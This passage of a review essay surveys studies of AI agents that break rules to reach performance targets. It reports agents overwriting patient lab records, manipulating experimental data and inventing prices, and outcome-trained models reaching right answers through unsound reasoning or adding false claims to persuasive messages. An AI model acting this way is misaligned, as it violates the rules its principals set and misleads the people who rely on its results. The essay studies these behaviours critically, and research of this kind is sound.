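*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence of what AI agents do when breaking a rule is the surest way to reach a target. In each of its 40 scenarios, a language model works through files and commands on a simulated computer. Each scenario gives the model a role, some rules and a performance target that conflicts with those rules.

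In one scenario, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and must invite at least 50 eligible people a day. The database holds 55 patients, but only 30 qualify. The other 25 have a laboratory result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10.0, and the agent can edit their records. One model, Minimax-M2.7, decided these results were probably data-entry errors and overwrote all 25.

The May 2026 version reports results for 12 models. The share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and was at least 25% for nine of the models. Each scenario had one form that told the agent to make sure it reached the target and another that only described the target as important. Across all models, an agent broke the rules in both forms of a scenario in 109 cases, only when told to reach the target in 50, and only under the softer wording in 30.

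Few of these violations came from ignorance of the rules. When the researchers later asked each model to judge its own runs, seven of the 11 models that had broken rules recognised at least 82% of their violations as unethical. Small changes in the setting had a large effect on how often agents broke the rules. Agents checking experimental results for a journal submission manipulated data in 66.7% of runs, while agents doing almost the same work for a grant renewal did so in 4.5%.

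The researchers told these agents their targets and rules, so the agents did not learn values from video or any other record of human behaviour. The study therefore bears only on the last two premises, that harmful means can be the surer route and that a system will choose whatever best serves its target. It does not show whether a reward learned from outcomes treats all means alike, or what means demonstrators leave unused.

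Even if those two premises hold, the study supports only limited conclusions. The researchers designed the scenarios so that cheating would be advantageous, so the rates don't show how often it would help in ordinary work. Other language models judged the runs, and no human checked their judgments. The 0.0% result shows that a capable agent can pursue a target without breaking the rules, at least in these 40 scenarios. Li and colleagues recommend training agents to treat rules as limits on which strategies are available, which is close to Nozick's idea of a side constraint.

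Training on results can also make harmful means more common. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and the researchers trained it on the one that most of the audience preferred, regardless of how that message won them over.

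Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The rates were mostly low. False claims in one model's sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, with almost no gain in sales, and disinformation in its social media posts rose from 1.66% to as much as 4.79%. In the other model's posts, disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same training. Of these experiments, this one matches the full argument most closely, and it suggests that the effect exists but is often small and doesn't always occur.

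### Grading the result or the work

If rewards depend only on results, the obvious remedy is to grade the work as well. Researchers have studied this most closely in mathematics, where a model writes out its reasoning before giving an answer. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of the two approaches, using school-level word problems. One model learned only from right answers, while another learned to imitate solutions that people had written. In both cases, a separate model helped choose the best of 96 attempts.

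The two models got similar shares of answers wrong, 16.6% and 14.8%. Among the right answers, however, the model trained on results made a reasoning mistake 12.4% of the time, compared with 4.4% for the imitator. One of its solutions reached the correct number of face masks using the claim that there are two days in a day. The gap is uncertain because the graders often disagreed. Counting only mistakes that both graders saw would lower the 12.4% to 2.1%, while counting mistakes that either grader saw would raise it to 22.8%.

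One of their findings counts against the premise that a reward learned from outcomes treats all means alike. They trained a reward model to predict whether the final answer would be right. Its scores for individual steps agreed with people's judgements 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time, probably because recognising a sound step was easier than working out the answer. Training a model on these scores instead of on right answers reduced reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to good answers.

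Later results on harder problems look worse. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students check two models' solutions to 146 competition problems. Both models had been trained by rewarding results. The answers were right 80.1% of the time, but the reasoning was sound only 39.7% of the time. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 of 31 answers were right and none had sound reasoning. The study didn't compare these models with models trained on their reasoning, so it can't show how much of the unsound reasoning came from rewarding results.

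*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for a different set of mathematics problems, where right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare. But an AI model did the grading, and Guo and colleagues found that AI graders struggle to detect flawed reasoning, which may explain part of the disagreement.

The same paper found many cases where models reached the right result with bad reasoning when asked which of two responses was better and why. It explains that a mathematics problem has many possible answers, so a faulty argument seldom reaches the right one, while a choice between two responses is easy to get right by luck. The courier's record is like the choice between two responses, because a parcel can only be outside or inside, and many different acts lead to either result.

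Rewarding a model's reasoning as well as its answers doesn't have to make it less accurate. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 tasks with rewards for right answers. They then cut its written reasoning short to see whether the answer changed. On 19 of the tasks, the answer depended less on the reasoning after training than before. Adding a reward for reasoning that affected the answer, and that another model could follow, corrected this without lowering accuracy. The study is about whether people can check a model's work. It is only indirectly about harmful means, because reasoning that doesn't affect the answer harms nobody.

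Customer service is closer to the courier's situation, because it has rules about how to treat people. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined three models on a benchmark that simulates an airline and a shop. In 27% to 78% of the successes the benchmark had credited, the model committed at least one violation, such as breaking company policy or inventing a price. Counting only successes without violations changed the ranking. In the shop, Mistral-Large-3 had beaten Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61%, but under the stricter count it lost by 16% to 27%.

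*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found rule violations in 48 of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, got a perfect score for its results. A perfect score can therefore hide many violations. One common violation, sending the customer a message and using a tool in the same step, is hardly harmful. The figures don't show that the agents broke the rules in order to succeed, and many of the violations look like carelessness.

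Uesato and colleagues note that grading the work requires people who understand the task. Anyone can measure how much power a computer chip uses, but judging each step of its design takes an expert. Grading the work also helps only if the graders object to the harmful means. El and Zou tried a second kind of training, in which the model also learned to predict a simulated audience's comments on each message. On average, harmful content increased about as much as it had with the first kind, probably because the audience had no way of knowing which claims were false.

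### Robots trained on human video

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether a robot that learns its reward from human video will choose harmful means, although several studies come close.

*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four robot policies on 97 simulated tasks, each with a safe solution and a more direct unsafe one. In one task, a robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate, but a bottle is resting on the can. The robot can move the bottle first, or pull the can away and let the bottle fall. The usual measure counts both as successes, since the can ends up on the plate.

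The robots completed 33.7% of the tasks, and 70.8% of those successes were unsafe. A general reminder to be safe made almost no difference. Describing the specific hazard cut the success rate to 22.0%, and 73.2% of the successes were still unsafe. The results show that unsafe routes to a goal are common and that measuring only success misses them. But the robots may have been unable to plan around the hazards, so the results don't show that they chose unsafe routes because those took less effort.

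The study also can't isolate the effect of human video. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) reports that the training data for the robot model GR00T N1 included 2,517 hours of first-person human video. Luo, Zhang and colleagues tested a later version, GR00T N1.7, along with three other policies. About 79% of its successes were unsafe, compared with 71% and 72% for two of the others. But it completed only 11% of the tasks, and the policies differed in many other ways.

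*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) tested a range of robot policies, including some that use latent actions, on instructions that would injure someone or create a hazard such as a fire if followed. Ten model families responded with movement every time. The test counts any movement above a small threshold as unsafe, so it measures whether a robot refuses a harmful order. It doesn't measure whether a robot would choose a harmful way to carry out a harmless order.

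Work on learning from human video usually leaves this question open. *EgoForesight* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains robots on such video, states that its results do not establish safety beyond the tasks and conditions tested. *SafeMimic* (2025) describes a robot that learns household tasks from a single video of a person. Sensibly, the robot gets its safety estimates from separate training in simulation rather than from the video.

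Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could film people taking objects from a shared cupboard after asking the owner, remove the sound, and train a reward model on the footage. They could then give a robot two ways to get an object that the reward model can't tell apart, one with the owner's permission and one without, and vary how often the owner agrees. Training a second reward model on the same footage with the requests labelled would show how much of the robot's behaviour came from leaving the requests out.
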